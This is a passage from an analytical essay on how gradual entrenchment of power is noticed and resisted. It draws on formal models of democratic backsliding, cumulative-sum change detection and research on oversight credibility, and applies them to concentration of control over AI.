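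A rough calculation shows why voters might let this happen. Suppose the incumbent is at 0.5, $\gamma$ is 0.3, and the voters' loss is the square of their distance from whoever governs. They lose 0.25 per period under the incumbent and would lose 1 under an extremist challenger, so keeping the incumbent reduces their immediate loss by 0.75. Suppose it also raises $\phi$ by 0.3. In the next period, there is a 0.3 chance that a challenger they really like appears, and an extra 0.3 chance that they then can't remove the incumbent, which would mean a loss of 0.25. The expected additional loss is $0.3\times0.3\times0.25$, or 0.0225. The total is higher because this loss recurs and a good replacement might have stayed for several periods. It can still be well below 0.75, and the voters face a similar choice the next time the challenger is an extremist.

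When the incumbent is appealing enough, or good challengers are rare enough, the incumbent takes every opportunity to weaken democracy and voters keep supporting the incumbent anyway. Luo and Przeworski call this "populism" in the working-paper version of *Democracy and Its Vulnerabilities* (2019). The voters consent knowingly, so it is debatable whether they have made a mistake by their own standards. But people who come of age later, and might have chosen differently, lose the choice too.

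In the opposite case, which Luo and Przeworski call "polarization," the incumbent is unpopular or attractive challengers are common, and voters want the incumbent gone whoever the challenger is. They react immediately. But an incumbent who will lose every fair election has nothing to gain from behaving well and can stay in office only by weakening democracy. Voters expect this and become more determined to remove the incumbent, which gives the incumbent more reason to keep weakening democracy.

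Democracy is safe between these extremes, when citizens find opposing politicians neither very attractive nor very unattractive. The threat of removal deters an incumbent only if voters carry it out when the incumbent takes a step and not otherwise. Under populism, voters keep the incumbent even after a step, and under polarization they remove the incumbent even without one, so incumbents benefit from restraint only between the two. Luo and Przeworski add the condition that citizens must let the more appealing incumbents gain some security in office. An opposition that treats every advantage an incumbent gains as the end of democracy may remove the incumbent's reason to stop there.

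These voters notice every step at once, so $N$ is zero in the timing condition $N+R<P$, and democracy can still be lost. The model assumes voters are this well informed, which real voters may not be, but it shows that better monitoring isn't enough in principle. If real backsliding works mostly like this, the hypothesis that institutions notice gradual entrenchment too late is about the wrong term.

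### When voters are not the ones who can stop it

Voters are only one possible restraint on an incumbent. A survey by Grillo and colleagues sorts the theories by who restrains the incumbent (voters, or other powerful people such as judges, legislators and party leaders) and by what the incumbent gains (a safer hold on office, or more authority while in it). Luo and Przeworski's model is about voters and the hold on office, while Howell, Shepsle and Wolton's is about other institutions and authority. Luo co-wrote both the survey and the first model, but the survey devotes considerable space to theories that disagree with that model.

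Models differ, for example, on how an incumbent's popularity affects the danger. In Luo and Przeworski's model, both very popular and very unpopular incumbents are dangerous. Hollyer, Klašnja and Titiunik look at the incumbent's own party, which can remove a leader who manipulates elections but may lose the next election by doing so. The party stands to lose more if the leader is more charismatic, so in their model danger rises with popularity. Helmke, Kroeger and Paine consider two parties that alternate in office and could each tilt the rules. Fear of retaliation restrains both, but only while neither can tilt the rules very far and both can tilt them to a similar extent. A party that acquires a much more powerful tool than its rival has less reason to fear retaliation.

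There is less evidence about these other restraints than about voters. Of the 37 empirical papers that Grillo and colleagues classify, only ten are about restraint by elites. Most of the other 27 are experiments in which people typically choose between hypothetical candidates. Such experiments can measure how many votes a candidate loses by attacking a court, but not whether judges or party leaders would do anything about the attack.

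In a dictatorship, the people best placed to remove a ruler are often the ruler's own allies. *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes* (Svolik, 2009) models a dictator who shares power with a ruling coalition and tries to take more of it, while the coalition threatens a coup to deter this. Svolik distinguishes "contested" dictatorships, where the allies can still remove the ruler, from "established" ones, where the ruler has gathered so much power that they no longer can. A later book (Svolik, 2012) explains why some dictators build a personal autocracy and keep it for decades while other regimes change leaders regularly.

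A ruler can move from contested to established by small steps because a coup is dangerous to the people who attempt it, and no single small grab for power seems worth that danger. After enough small grabs, stopping the ruler would justify the risk, but a coup would probably fail. This gives a sharper point of no return than the ten-step table, but only for the ruler's allies, since a mass uprising might still bring down a ruler whom no ally dares to challenge.

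### How small abuses divide an opposition

Luo and Przeworski treat the electorate as a single voter, so their model leaves out disagreement among a leader's opponents. In *The Anatomy of Democratic Backsliding*, Haggard and Kaufman (2021) argue that incremental abuses of power "divide and disorient" the opposition. Each abuse is legally ambiguous and often popular. Some opponents want to resist it with everything they have, while others think it tolerable or hope it will be the last, since they can't be sure what the leader intends.

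Venezuela shows how much such divisions can hurt an opposition. The 1999 constitution gave Chávez new powers, but an elected assembly had drafted it and it allowed citizens to force a recall vote, so moderates had reasons to see it as democratic. In 2002 some opposition leaders and senior officers arrested Chávez. Their civilian leader, Pedro Carmona, announced he would scrap the constitution and dissolve the legislature, and support for the takeover collapsed. Chávez could now pose as the defender of democracy, and he purged the military. The opposition then tried a strike in the oil industry, after which the government dismissed 19,000 workers. In 2004 the opposition tried the recall vote and lost. It boycotted the 2005 congressional elections, which gave Chávez complete control of the legislature. By Haggard and Kaufman's measure, Venezuela stopped being a democracy in 2006, eight years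 after Chávez's first victory.

*When Does Backsliding Lead to Breakdown* compares Venezuela with Bolivia, Ecuador, Thailand and Turkey, and attributes much of the difference in outcomes to the oppositions' choices. Irregular attempts to remove the incumbent contributed to democratic breakdown, while more moderate responses gave oppositions time until the next election. This fits Luo and Przeworski's warning about opposing an incumbent unconditionally. But the extra time helps the opposition much less when the incumbent uses it too. In the ten-step illustration, waiting for an election is sensible at 50% but close to giving up at 4%.

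A division of this kind can also sustain itself. *How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game* (2025) models a population in which some people do not punish those who break democratic norms, but do punish anyone who confronts the norm-breakers. This deters confrontation, and norm-breaking persists. The model assumes that the people who excuse norm-breakers are largely the same people who punish their critics, which seems plausible for loyal partisans but less so for everyone else.

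Haggard and Kaufman say the idea that small steps themselves cause the damage is a hypothesis worth taking seriously, but that firmer claims would need a closer study of the timing of each measure. They also selected only countries where democracy had already declined, so their sample can't show how often a government takes a few such steps and then stops or loses office.

The study's most hopeful result is that backsliding ended in authoritarian rule in none of the five countries that began as full liberal democracies, compared with eight of the eleven that began with competitive elections but weaker courts and rights. This suggests that strong institutions postpone the point of no return, perhaps indefinitely. But in four of the five (Brazil, Greece, Poland and the United States), the decline began only in 2016 or 2017, and the study ends in 2019, which is too soon to tell whether those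 countries were resisting authoritarian rule or just moving toward it more slowly. The fifth, Hungary, had been declining since 2011, and it fell below the democratic threshold in a later version of the same data.

### Companies, and drift that nobody intends

Grillo and colleagues avoid the word "erosion" because it suggests a spontaneous process, whereas every theory they review assumes people who want power and take steps to keep it. Most of the models about voters also treat elections as the remedy, and neither assumption is safe to make about power over AI.

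Companies do at least have goals. For a dominant AI provider, the counterpart of $\phi$ is the probability that it stays dominant when its customers or regulators want to end its dominance. It could raise that probability by signing exclusive contracts, using formats that no rival can read, or hiring a regulator's best staff. In something like Luo and Przeworski's populism, customers might knowingly accept more dependence because the product is better than any alternative. They may well resist less than the voters in the model. The model's electorate weighs the full effect of its decision, but each customer decides alone, and one customer's refusal hardly changes the provider's position.

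A company, however, operates under a state that can fine it, regulate it or break it up. A government that has captured its own courts faces no comparable domestic authority. This makes corporate concentration easier to reverse than a captured government, provided the state stays independent of the company. In the finance ministry's case, the state isn't independent, because the ministry needs the company's system to do its work. Regulators also have no deadline for deciding whether to act, so they can keep postponing the decision.

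Svolik's distinction applies more directly. A chief executive whom the board can dismiss resembles a contested ruler, and a founder who holds most of the voting shares resembles an established one. For an AI company, the formal rules may matter less than whether the directors could dismiss the chief executive and still have a working company afterwards.

Undirected drift is much less dangerous than a purposeful incumbent. If each of the ten steps were equally likely to raise or lower the share the opposition needs by one point, the opposition's chance of winning after all ten would be about 72% on average, slightly below the original 77%, because most of the steps would cancel out. Only one of the 1,024 possible sequences would raise that share at every step.

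The process becomes dangerous if it is biased, which can happen even if nobody wants control. If seven steps in ten go against the opposition on average, the opposition's chance falls to about 42%. AI adoption could have such a bias if every new use saves somebody money and reversing it costs money, as when the audit office in the invented case dismissed half its investigators. Whether real adoption weakens oversight more often than it strengthens it is an empirical question, which can't be settled with models of ambitious presidents.

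Deterrence can't prevent drift, because nobody is planning it. Drift should be easier to repair, though, since nobody is hiding the steps or choosing the next one to do the most damage. That advantage may not last, because once a minister or a company notices how much power they have gained from the accumulated changes, they have a reason to defend them.

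## Why sudden changes are easier to notice than slow ones

Drift is easiest to repair before anyone has a reason to defend it, so somebody has to notice it early. The people best placed to do so usually work for an oversight body, meaning a court, regulator, auditor or news organisation that watches the powerful and can raise an alarm. Their evidence is noisy. Complaints to an audit office rise and fall from month to month even when nothing is wrong, so one bad month proves little. Waiting for more data improves the evidence but leaves less time to act.

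Statisticians have studied for decades how to detect a change quickly without raising too many false alarms, partly for factories, where an inspector wants to know soon after a machine slips out of adjustment but doesn't want to stop the line whenever a few parts come out badly. Their work partly supports and partly contradicts the common belief that slow changes escape notice.

### How much evidence to wait for

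Suppose a watcher takes one reading of some indicator in every period. While all is well, the readings scatter around zero in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so every size below is in units of the noise. The watcher wants to know whether the average has jumped to $d$. The cumulative-sum test keeps a running score,

$$S_t=\max\left(0,\;S_{t-1}+d\,x_t-\frac{d^2}{2}\right),$$

where $x_t$ is the latest reading. The amount added each time, $d\,x_t-d^2/2$, is the logarithm of how much more probable that reading is if the jump has happened than if it hasn't. The score can't fall below zero, so a long quiet spell doesn't build up a credit that would hide a later change.

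The watcher raises the alarm when the score reaches a threshold. At a threshold of 6.9, the natural logarithm of 1,000, the watcher waits until the recent readings are about 1,000 times more probable with a change than without one. False alarms (warnings when no change is under way) then occur about once in 1,000 periods. Suppose $d$ is 3 and the readings are 0.2, −0.5, 3.4 and 2.6. The first two would push the score below zero, so it stays at zero. The third adds 5.7 and the fourth adds 3.3. The score is then 9.0, so the watcher raises the alarm.

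After a real jump, the readings average $d$, so the score rises by an average of $d^2/2$ per period. The alarm comes after about $6.9/(d^2/2)$ periods, which is about 1.5 periods for a jump of 3.

In a steady drift of $c$ per period, the average is $c$ after one period, $2c$ after two, and so on. A watcher who knows $c$ can adapt the test to it, and the reading in period $k$ then adds $c^2k^2/2$ on average. Over $n$ periods this comes to roughly $c^2n^3/6$, so the alarm comes after about

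$$\left(\frac{6\times 6.9}{c^2}\right)^{1/3}$$

periods.

| Change in the indicator | Periods until the alarm | Distance moved by then |
|---|---|---|
| Jump of 3 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Jump of 1 | 14 | 1 |
| Jump of 0.5 | 55 | 0.5 |
| Drift of 0.1 per period | 16 | 1.6 |
| Drift of 0.01 per period | 75 | 0.7 |

The drift of 0.1 takes about ten times as long to notice as the jump of 3, because its early readings provide almost no evidence. The first reading adds 0.005 to the score on average, and the sixteenth adds 1.28. But a jump of 0.5 takes much longer to notice than either, so a change has to be large as well as sudden to be easy to notice.

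Demanding stronger evidence delays detection only slightly. A threshold of 9.2 would cut false alarms to about one in 10,000 periods, and the watcher would notice the drift of 0.1 after 18 periods instead of 16. Tripling the noise would double the delay to about 33 periods, because the same drift would amount to only a third as many noise units per period. It would delay the detection of a jump by a larger factor, since a jump of 3 would become a jump of 1 and take nine times as long to notice.

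A real oversight body would also watch more than one indicator. If 100 independent indicators each gave a false alarm every 1,000 periods, the body would get one about every ten periods. It could return to one false alarm every 1,000 periods by raising each threshold to 11.5, but it would then take three more periods to notice the drift.

### Why slower might be safer

The last column of the table counts against the idea that slow change is the more dangerous kind. The watcher notices the slower drift later, but the indicator has moved less than half as far by then. Suppose the point of no return comes when the indicator reaches 3. A drift of 0.1 gets there in period 30, so an alarm in period 16 leaves 14 periods in which to respond. A drift of 0.01 gets there in period 300, so an alarm in period 75 leaves 225. A jump of 3 gets there at once. In the timing condition $N+R<P$, slower drift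 increases $N$ but increases $P$ by more.

If institutions do miss gradual entrenchment, it is probably because they fall well short of this watcher. The formula is an approximation, and it favors the watcher by assuming they already know what to measure, what its normal level is, and how fast it will drift if it drifts at all.

Not knowing the indicator's normal level may be the most damaging kind of ignorance. Someone who has forgotten what the indicator looked like ten years ago will compare it with recent experience. If the baseline is the average of the previous five periods, a drift of 0.1 per period puts the latest reading only 0.3 above it on average, and the gap stays at 0.3 however much the indicator has changed in total. With noise of 1, that person might never see anything alarming. Newly appointed officials start in this position unless a predecessor kept records.

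Not knowing how fast a change will happen also makes it harder to detect. A test designed to detect a jump of 3 counts a reading as evidence of a change only if it is above 1.5. With a drift of 0.1 per period, the average reading doesn't reach 1.5 until period 15, and until then the test mostly counts the drift as evidence that nothing has happened. An agency organised around emergencies has roughly the same problem with gradual changes.

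The delay also depends on the time between readings. With yearly readings, 16 periods is 16 years, which spans several governments. Quarterly readings with the same noise would cut the delay to about ten years if each quarter's noise were independent of the last. In practice, the same recession or scandal may distort several readings in a row.

### Whether people notice slow changes

People don't keep cumulative sums in their heads, so we need experiments to find out how well they notice slow changes. *When misconduct goes unnoticed* (Gino and Bazerman, 2009) reported what looked like direct evidence that observers tolerate misconduct more readily when it worsens gradually. The result has not held up, but the design is worth knowing because it closely resembles the problem here.

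In the first of four studies, 76 people looked at photographs of a jar of pennies and decided whether to approve an estimate of the money in it. Approving an estimate meant signing a statement that they believed it was within 10% of the truth. They earned 4% of every estimate they approved, so inflated estimates paid better. But one time in ten, a computer checked the estimate and took $5 from anyone who had approved a bad one. The jar always held about $10. For half the participants, the estimates stayed near $10 for ten rounds and then jumped to $14. For the other half, they rose by about 40 cents a round to the same $14. Both groups then saw identical estimates for six rounds. The gradual group approved 52% of these, and the abrupt group approved 24%.

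Participants who noticed the inflation could still have approved the estimates for the money, since approving a $14 estimate earned 56 cents against an expected penalty of 50 cents. In the second study, 74 people went through twelve such rounds and were then paid to give accurate estimates of their own. These averaged $11.14 in the gradual group and $10.23 in the abrupt group, which suggested that the gradual increase had shifted people's perception, though by only about a quarter of the distance to $14.

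In February 2025 Bazerman reported on Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's collaborators account for the data in their joint work, having lost faith in the paper's claims after taking part in a direct replication of a representative study that did not confirm the original result. Bazerman also reported that Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies and that Bazerman had never had the raw data. Harvard revoked Gino's tenure that May after allegations of research fraud, according to GBH News' *In extremely rare move, Harvard revokes tenure and cuts ties* (2025). Gino denies any academic misconduct, as Byrne (2025) reported in *After Losing Tenure, Francesca Gino Maintains Her Innocence*. The failed replication alone is reason enough to give the 52% and 24% no weight, though it doesn't show that people are good at noticing gradual misconduct.

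There is also some evidence against the assumption that serious misconduct usually develops gradually. *The Road to Bribery and Corruption* reports four experiments in which participants were more likely to commit severe corruption when the opportunity came directly than when they had first engaged in minor corruption. The experiments did not test whether people notice misconduct, but if officials behave like the participants, some serious abuses may happen suddenly and so be easier to notice.

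*Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (Liu, Snell and colleagues, 2025) reports a more reliable experiment on perception. Participants saw a graph of a town's winters that showed either the average temperature each winter or only whether the local lake had frozen. The researchers matched the strength of the trend in the two sets of data, as they explain in *Informing the Boiling Frog*.

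Among 799 participants, those who saw the frozen-or-not lake graph rated the impact of climate change 0.40 standard deviations higher than those who saw the temperature graph (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.54). At that effect size, a random person from the lake group would give a higher rating than a random person from the temperature group about 61% of the time. SciCommBites' *Graphs that make the frog jump* reports average ratings out of 10 of 7.5 for the lake group and 6.6 for the temperature group when the town was invented, and 7.8 and 6.7 when the lakes were real.

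One reason may be that people respond more strongly to a slow change when they mistake it for a sudden one. In follow-up experiments with 398 people, 73% of those who saw the lake graph thought the pattern had changed noticeably at some point, compared with 56% of those who saw temperatures, according to SciCommBites. In both groups, people who saw such a point rated the impact higher. Liu and colleagues call the sudden shift an "illusion" because the underlying trend was gradual.

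This is moderate support for the idea that suddenness attracts attention. The temperature group still gave an average rating of 6.6, so it hadn't missed the change. Both groups also saw eighty years on a single page and could compare later winters with early ones, a comparison that somebody living through the change lacks. Neither group had to decide whether to raise an alarm. A display that makes a real trend look like a jump might also make a run of bad luck look like one, which would lead to more false alarms. Reducing temperatures to "frozen" and "not frozen" normally throws information away, so a statistical test would usually do worse with the version that people find more striking.

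### A slow change that experts dispute

Political scientists have measured democracy for decades but still disagree about whether it has recently declined worldwide. The Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem) project, which relies heavily on experts' ratings of each country's institutions, counted 100 democracies in 2011 and 91 in 2023, as Roberts, Bunce and colleagues report in *Global Challenges to Democracy*. In 2023 it classified 42 countries as moving towards autocracy and 18 as expanding democratic practices.

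Little and Meng (2024), in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, looked instead at indicators that need little judgement, such as how well incumbents do in elections. They found little evidence of a global decline in democracy over the past decade. *Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion* describes the two explanations they considered for the discrepancy with expert ratings. Would-be autocrats may have become subtler, doing damage that election results don't yet reflect, or experts may have become more sensitive after years of news about democratic decline. Little and Meng think both could be true but lean towards the second explanation.

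They also pointed out how much V-Dem's experts disagree. Typically five to ten people score a country in a given year, and the standard deviation of their answers to the same question averages 20 to 25% of the scale. Suppose eight experts score a country with a standard deviation of 22%. If their errors are independent, the simple average of their scores has a standard deviation of about 8%. A country that loses 1% of the scale every year then drifts by about an eighth of that standard deviation a year, and the ideal watcher notices after about 14 years.

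That estimate may be too pessimistic, because a strict expert is probably strict every year, and constant strictness doesn't affect changes in the score. But it leaves out Little and Meng's main worry, that all the experts may be getting stricter together. Hiring more experts wouldn't fix this. If every expert marks a country down by an extra 1% of the scale each year, a healthy democracy's score falls as fast as that of a democracy declining by 1% a year under constant standards, and the cumulative-sum test raises the same alarm for both. Experts could also become more lenient if they get used to worse conditions.

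V-Dem's researchers replied in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* (2024) that projects like theirs must always balance covering the whole concept of democracy against the risk of bias. They also criticized gaps in Little and Meng's data and problems with applying the objective index to individual countries.

The earlier ten-step illustration shows why the objection about individual countries is strong. After four steps the incumbent's chance of winning had risen from 23% to 60%, but a watcher who looked only at who won would get one reading per election, and each would add about 0.31 to the score on average. Reaching 6.9 would take 22 elections, or 88 years if elections come every four years. Pooling many countries makes election results far more informative about the world, but the citizens of any one country still learn little about their own.

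A compromise is to find the observable facts that best predict experts' past scores and use them to estimate recent scores. *Measuring Backsliding with Observables* (2024) did this for three well-known indices and found that backsliding started later and was milder than some of the indices suggest, with at most a modest decline in the average level of democracy. Even within V-Dem's figures, the size of the decline depends heavily on the choice of average. Roberts and colleagues report that in 2023 the average country was back at its 1998 level, while the population-weighted average, which India heavily influences, was back at its 1985 level.

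People in the affected countries could still notice the change. Little and Meng, in *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding* (2024), say that everyone in the dispute agrees that backsliding is happening in at least some places. Chávez's opponents in Venezuela were trying to remove him years before the country stopped being a democracy by Haggard and Kaufman's measure. The dispute is stronger evidence that a slow change is hard to prove to a sceptic than that nobody suspects it. This distinction matters for oversight bodies because a court or a regulator generally needs proof.

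### What there is to measure in AI

Watchers of AI have much less data to work with. Companies have sold general-purpose chatbots on a large scale for only about four years, so a yearly indicator that began in 2022 would have given five readings by now. A drift would have to be nearly 0.6 noise units a year for the ideal watcher to notice it that quickly. Watchers have also had no settled period from which to learn what is normal. Use of AI is growing fast for ordinary reasons, and a watcher would have to separate that growth from a dangerous concentration of power within it.

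Concentration can in principle be measured, most familiarly by market share. Economists often square each firm's percentage share and add up the results, so that a monopoly scores 10,000 and ten equal firms score 1,000. Suppose four companies take 40, 30, 20 and 10% of the revenue from hosted models. The index is 3,000. Now suppose that open models running on thousands of different owners' machines do 40% of all AI work, and the four companies divide the rest in the same proportions. Measured by work, the index is about 1,080. Nobody knows the true figure for open models, because people can run downloaded weights without telling anyone. Taking more measurements won't remove this error, and if the uncounted share is changing, the trend will be wrong as well as the level.

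Another measure to watch is the lag between the best closed models and the best open ones, since a growing lag would mean that a few developers had abilities nobody else could get. The British estimates that Commey cites put the lag at four to seven months. If we treat that range as noise of about 1.5 months either way, and the lag grows by half a month a year, someone measuring it yearly would need about seven years to notice the growth. By then the lag would have grown by more than three and a half months. This estimate of the detection time is optimistic, since part of the range may come from disagreement about what it means for one model to match another.

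Ownership of chips and data centres may be easier to measure, because the equipment is large and expensive. But it is weak evidence of who controls the work done on that equipment, because a cloud company can own machines that a hundred competing customers use.

All of these measure concentration, but entrenchment is harder to measure with market statistics. In the finance ministry's case, the useful numbers would have been how many investigators the audit office still had and how long the ministry would need to replace its AI system. A dated log of events such as appointments, dismissals and contract extensions might have been even more useful. Democratic Erosion (2025) recommends this kind of event data for showing how erosion and resistance happen in practice, but warns that it is hard to combine into a score for comparing countries.

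Dependence sometimes becomes visible suddenly when the supply stops. During Fable's suspension in June 2026, any customer could measure how much work had stopped, which was probably a more accurate measure of dependence than several years of market-share figures. Like the lake graph, the suspension turned a slow change into a sudden one, although this time the jump was real.

### Seeing a release and seeing an error

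Anyone interested could see Moonshot publish Kimi K3's weights, but nobody could tell from the download page whether this was a mistake. The time until noticing, $N$, therefore has two parts: the time until somebody sees a change, and the time until somebody recognises it as an error. For a public release, the first part is practically zero, but the second can be very long.

Suppose a country has about 100 serious computer break-ins a month, with ordinary variation of about ten either way, and someone publishes a model that helps attackers. If break-ins jump to 130 a month, a rise of three noise units, the ideal watcher notices within two months. If they rise to 110, it takes about 14 months, and if they rise to 105, about four and a half years. Attackers also need time to learn what a model can do, so break-ins may instead climb by one a month. This is the drift of 0.1 in the table, and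 the watcher raises the alarm in month 16. The harm from a sudden release then builds slowly, with all the difficulties of a slow political change, while the weights remain public the whole time.

The alarm would not show which model was responsible either. Several developers may have released models in those 16 months, and a hosted model, an older open one or a new criminal gang could have caused part of the rise. People who favoured the release could therefore reasonably dispute that it was the cause.

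Rare catastrophes give even less warning. If a published model creates a 5% chance each month that somebody causes a disaster, there is still a 54% chance that the first year passes without one, which many people would take as proof that the fears had been exaggerated. Testing a model before publishing it avoids this wait, although the testers may still disagree about how much harm an ability would do in practice.

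Gradual entrenchment has a similar gap between the event and the error. The ministry in the invented case hid nothing, but each step had an innocent explanation. Real cases can be just as ambiguous. Before Brazil's 2022 election, President Jair Bolsonaro pressed the legislature to adopt paper ballots. Critics thought he was preparing to reject the result, while supporters thought paper ballots would make the count more trustworthy. The critics had political interests of their own, which gave supporters a reason to discount their warnings.

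A sudden event still has the advantage of giving people a date around which to organise the argument, even when nobody can tell at first whether the event is an error. Moonshot's countdown did this in Washington, whereas a ministry that hands its AI system one more task every few months sets no such deadline.

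## Why warnings about gradual change are hard to act on

Suppose a government publicly announces a plan to reorganise the courts, or a ministry announces another task for its AI system. Even if someone quickly notices that the step is suspicious, people may disagree about its purpose, and while they disagree, most of them will do nothing. In that case $N$ is short, but $R$ keeps growing for as long as the people who could act remain unconvinced.

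### A reform with two possible purposes

*A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (Chiopris, Nalepa and Vanberg, 2025) tries to explain why voters who oppose authoritarian rule sometimes help to bring it about. In the paper's model, a government carries out a reform that gives it more freedom to act, and citizens then decide whether to keep the government. Its leader is either an "ideologue", who wants the reform only to pass ambitious policies, or a "closet autocrat", who wants the same policies but also wants power for its own sake. Citizens know roughly how common each type is, but not which type their leader is.

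The survey by Grillo and colleagues gives a compact version. Let $\rho$, between 0 and 1, be the size of the reform. The leader can then choose any policy from 0 to $\rho$, and both types choose $\rho$ because both want to go as far as they can. Citizens would like a policy of $\beta$, and the challenger would leave policy at 0. Citizens lose the square of the distance between the policy and $\beta$, plus a further $\rho^2$ if the leader is a closet autocrat, which has probability $\alpha$. If both types propose the same reform, citizens keep the leader when

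$$(\rho-\beta)^2+\alpha\rho^2\le\beta^2,\quad\text{or}\quad \rho\le\frac{2\beta}{1+\alpha}.$$

With $\beta=0.4$ and $\alpha=0.25$, citizens accept any reform up to 0.64. Both types of leader therefore propose exactly 0.64, and citizens learn nothing about the leader from the proposal. Citizens would lose 0.16 under the challenger, 0.06 under an ideologue and 0.47 under a closet autocrat. Their average loss under the incumbent is also 0.16, so on average they do equally well by keeping the incumbent. But one time in four the incumbent is a closet autocrat, and citizens regret their vote because they lose nearly three times what they would have lost under the challenger.

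These citizens paid attention and cared about democracy. Reading the reform more closely would not have helped, because an honest leader would have proposed the same text. A smaller reform would have been better for them (the best size here is 0.32), though it would have given them a policy of 0.32 when they wanted 0.4. But once the leader had proposed 0.64, their only alternative was a challenger who would change nothing.

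Nalepa (2020), in *Transitional justice and authoritarian backsliding*, applied an early version of the model to Poland. After the Law and Justice party won the 2015 election, it replaced liberal judges on the constitutional court with sympathisers and said it was finishing the removal of communist-era influence. This explanation had some basis, since Poland had hardly vetted its judges after communism, partly because the same court had struck down the vetting laws. Both a sincere anti-communist and someone who wanted a compliant court might have done what the party did.

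Chiopris and colleagues report that a survey experiment in Poland clearly supports their model. *Democratic Backsliding in Poland in Light of Rule of Law Accountability* (Chiopris and Nalepa, 2024) describes another experiment, conducted around the 2019 elections. It found that uncertainty about a leader's intentions made citizens with less experience of democratic rule more willing to re-elect a leader making sweeping changes. But Nalepa's surveys also showed a polarised country, which fits Svolik's rival explanation that voters recognise an attack on democracy and put up with it because they dislike the other side more. Evidence about a leader's intentions could change the minds of voters who are uncertain about them, but probably not those who already recognise the attack.

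### When people doubt the oversight body too

Most citizens depend on reporters, courts and auditors to investigate a government, but they may distrust the motives of these investigators too. *When oversight is contested, citizens are less likely to hold incumbents accountable* (Steimer 2026) describes a model of this problem by the political scientists Robert Gulotty and Zhaotian Luo. Luo also co-wrote the model in which voters see every step.

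The leader moves first, after learning privately whether there is an opportunity to undermine democracy. Such opportunities are rare. The leader then chooses among three actions:

- A clean action takes a little extra effort and leaves nothing for anyone to misread.
- A harmless but ambiguous action looks suspicious and does no damage. Luo's example is President Trump's wish to join the presidents on Mount Rushmore.
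- A subversive action looks equally ambiguous from outside but does damage democracy. It is possible only when an opportunity has come up.

The oversight body detects an ambiguous action, which may be harmless or subversive, with probability $q$. It then investigates, obtains evidence of some strength, and decides whether to criticise the leader. It cannot criticise a clean action. An honest body criticises only when its evidence is strong enough, while a malicious one criticises whenever it can. Citizens see only whether the body criticises the leader, and then keep or remove the leader. They prefer this leader to the challenger, but would remove the leader if they were sure enough that the action was subversive.

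This game can settle into two very different patterns. In one, citizens remove the leader after any criticism. A leader with no opportunity to subvert then takes the clean action, because it has almost no downside and an ambiguous action could get the leader removed. The only ambiguous actions left are subversive ones, so citizens are right to believe every warning, even one from a malicious body.

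Whether a leader with an opportunity will take it depends on $q$. Say that staying in office is worth 1 to the leader, and that successful subversion adds $b$. The clean action is then worth about 1 and the subversive one $(1-q)(1+b)$, so the leader behaves when

$$q>\frac{b}{1+b}.$$

Detection has to be more than 50% likely if subversion would double the value of office ($b=1$), and more than 75% likely if subversion would quadruple that value.

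In the other pattern, citizens ignore criticism, so the leader has no reason to take clean actions. The leader subverts democracy at every opportunity and does ambiguous but harmless things the rest of the time. Because opportunities are rare, most of the suspicious actions the oversight body finds are harmless. Its warnings are therefore weak evidence, and citizens have good reason to ignore them. Both patterns can occur in the same country with the same laws and investigators, so an oversight body's power depends partly on whether people already expect others to act on its warnings.

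### How caution can cost credibility

Gulotty and Luo show that criticising only when the evidence is overwhelming can backfire for an oversight body that is trying to win over people who ignore it.

To see why, suppose the oversight body has detected 1,000 ambiguous actions, of which 100 are subversive. Citizens think there is a 5% chance that the body is malicious. The table compares three standards of evidence that an honest body might use. The error rates are invented, but they are consistent with a single test used at three cutoffs.

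| Standard of an honest body | Subversive actions it criticises | Harmless actions it criticises | Chance a warning is right if the body is certainly honest | Chance a warning comes from a malicious body | Chance a warning is right overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 84% | 16% | 37% | 19% | 32% |
| Middling | 50% | 2.3% | 71% | 43% | 45% |
| Strict | 16% | 0.13% | 93% | 75% | 30% |

If everyone knew that the body was honest, a stricter standard would always make its warnings more believable. Gulotty and Luo call this the caution effect. But a malicious body criticises everything regardless of the honest body's standard, so when the honest body warns less often, a larger share of the warnings that citizens might hear would come from a malicious one. Gulotty and Luo call this the fake news effect, and under the strict standard it outweighs the caution effect. If citizens want to be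 at least 40% sure before they remove a leader they otherwise like, only the middling standard persuades them.

This changes the advice from the statistics of detection, where the benefits of a high threshold seemed to far outweigh its drawbacks. An oversight body that has to persuade a suspicious public may damage its reputation by using the same threshold.

Real oversight bodies can make their warnings more convincing in ways that the model leaves out. They can publish their evidence, and a court gives reasons that other lawyers can check. They also build a record over many cases, whereas the model has a single body that issues at most one warning. A warning from a former supporter of the leader should also be more convincing, since that person is unlikely to be malicious. The result therefore applies best where the evidence is secret or too technical for outsiders to judge, which may often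 be true of AI.

### Stealth and excuses

Gulotty and Luo's two patterns correspond to different ways of getting away with an abuse. A leader who acts by stealth hopes nobody will find out, and loses office if somebody does. Steimer's example is Watergate. President Nixon's allies tried to discredit the investigators, but in a July 1973 poll only 17% of Americans thought the press was just out to get Nixon. He resigned the following year.

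A leader who has an excuse doesn't need to act in secret. Shortly before Thaksin Shinawatra won Thailand's 2001 election, the country's anti-corruption commission found that he had failed to report some of his assets. Thaksin called it an honest mistake, and his lawyers said the commission was biased. Although the commission's warning was widely known, the Constitutional Court, a new institution unsure of its public support, acquitted him by eight votes to seven.

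More investigators, better data and faster reporting all raise $q$. A higher $q$ deters stealth, but it doesn't deter excuses as long as citizens ignore what the investigators find. The finance ministry in the invented case relied entirely on excuses. A larger audit office might have objected earlier, but the minister could have dismissed the objection as a bid for more staff.

Leaders could remove the ambiguity themselves. Ingham argues that democracy is more stable when officials avoid actions of uncertain legitimacy, even ones the rules allow, because citizens react to such actions in conflicting ways. Avoiding them is close to the clean action in the model. It puts the burden on the person taking the step, who usually knows its purpose, so the oversight body doesn't have to prove a bad one. But leaders will accept that burden only if refusing it has consequences for them, and it has none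 in the pattern where citizens ignore warnings.

### Twenty-six amendments and one vote

People who want to protect democracy can also disagree with each other. *Alarm or Caution?* (Somer and McCoy, 2026) divides them into three groups. Alarmists see an imminent threat and want extraordinary action, such as a general strike, before it is too late. Cautioners see some violations but no imminent danger, and want the opposition to keep to its normal work in parliament and the courts until the evidence is stronger. Strategic alarmists share the alarmists' fears but stay with normal politics as far as they can, often because they doubt the public would follow them into anything more drastic.

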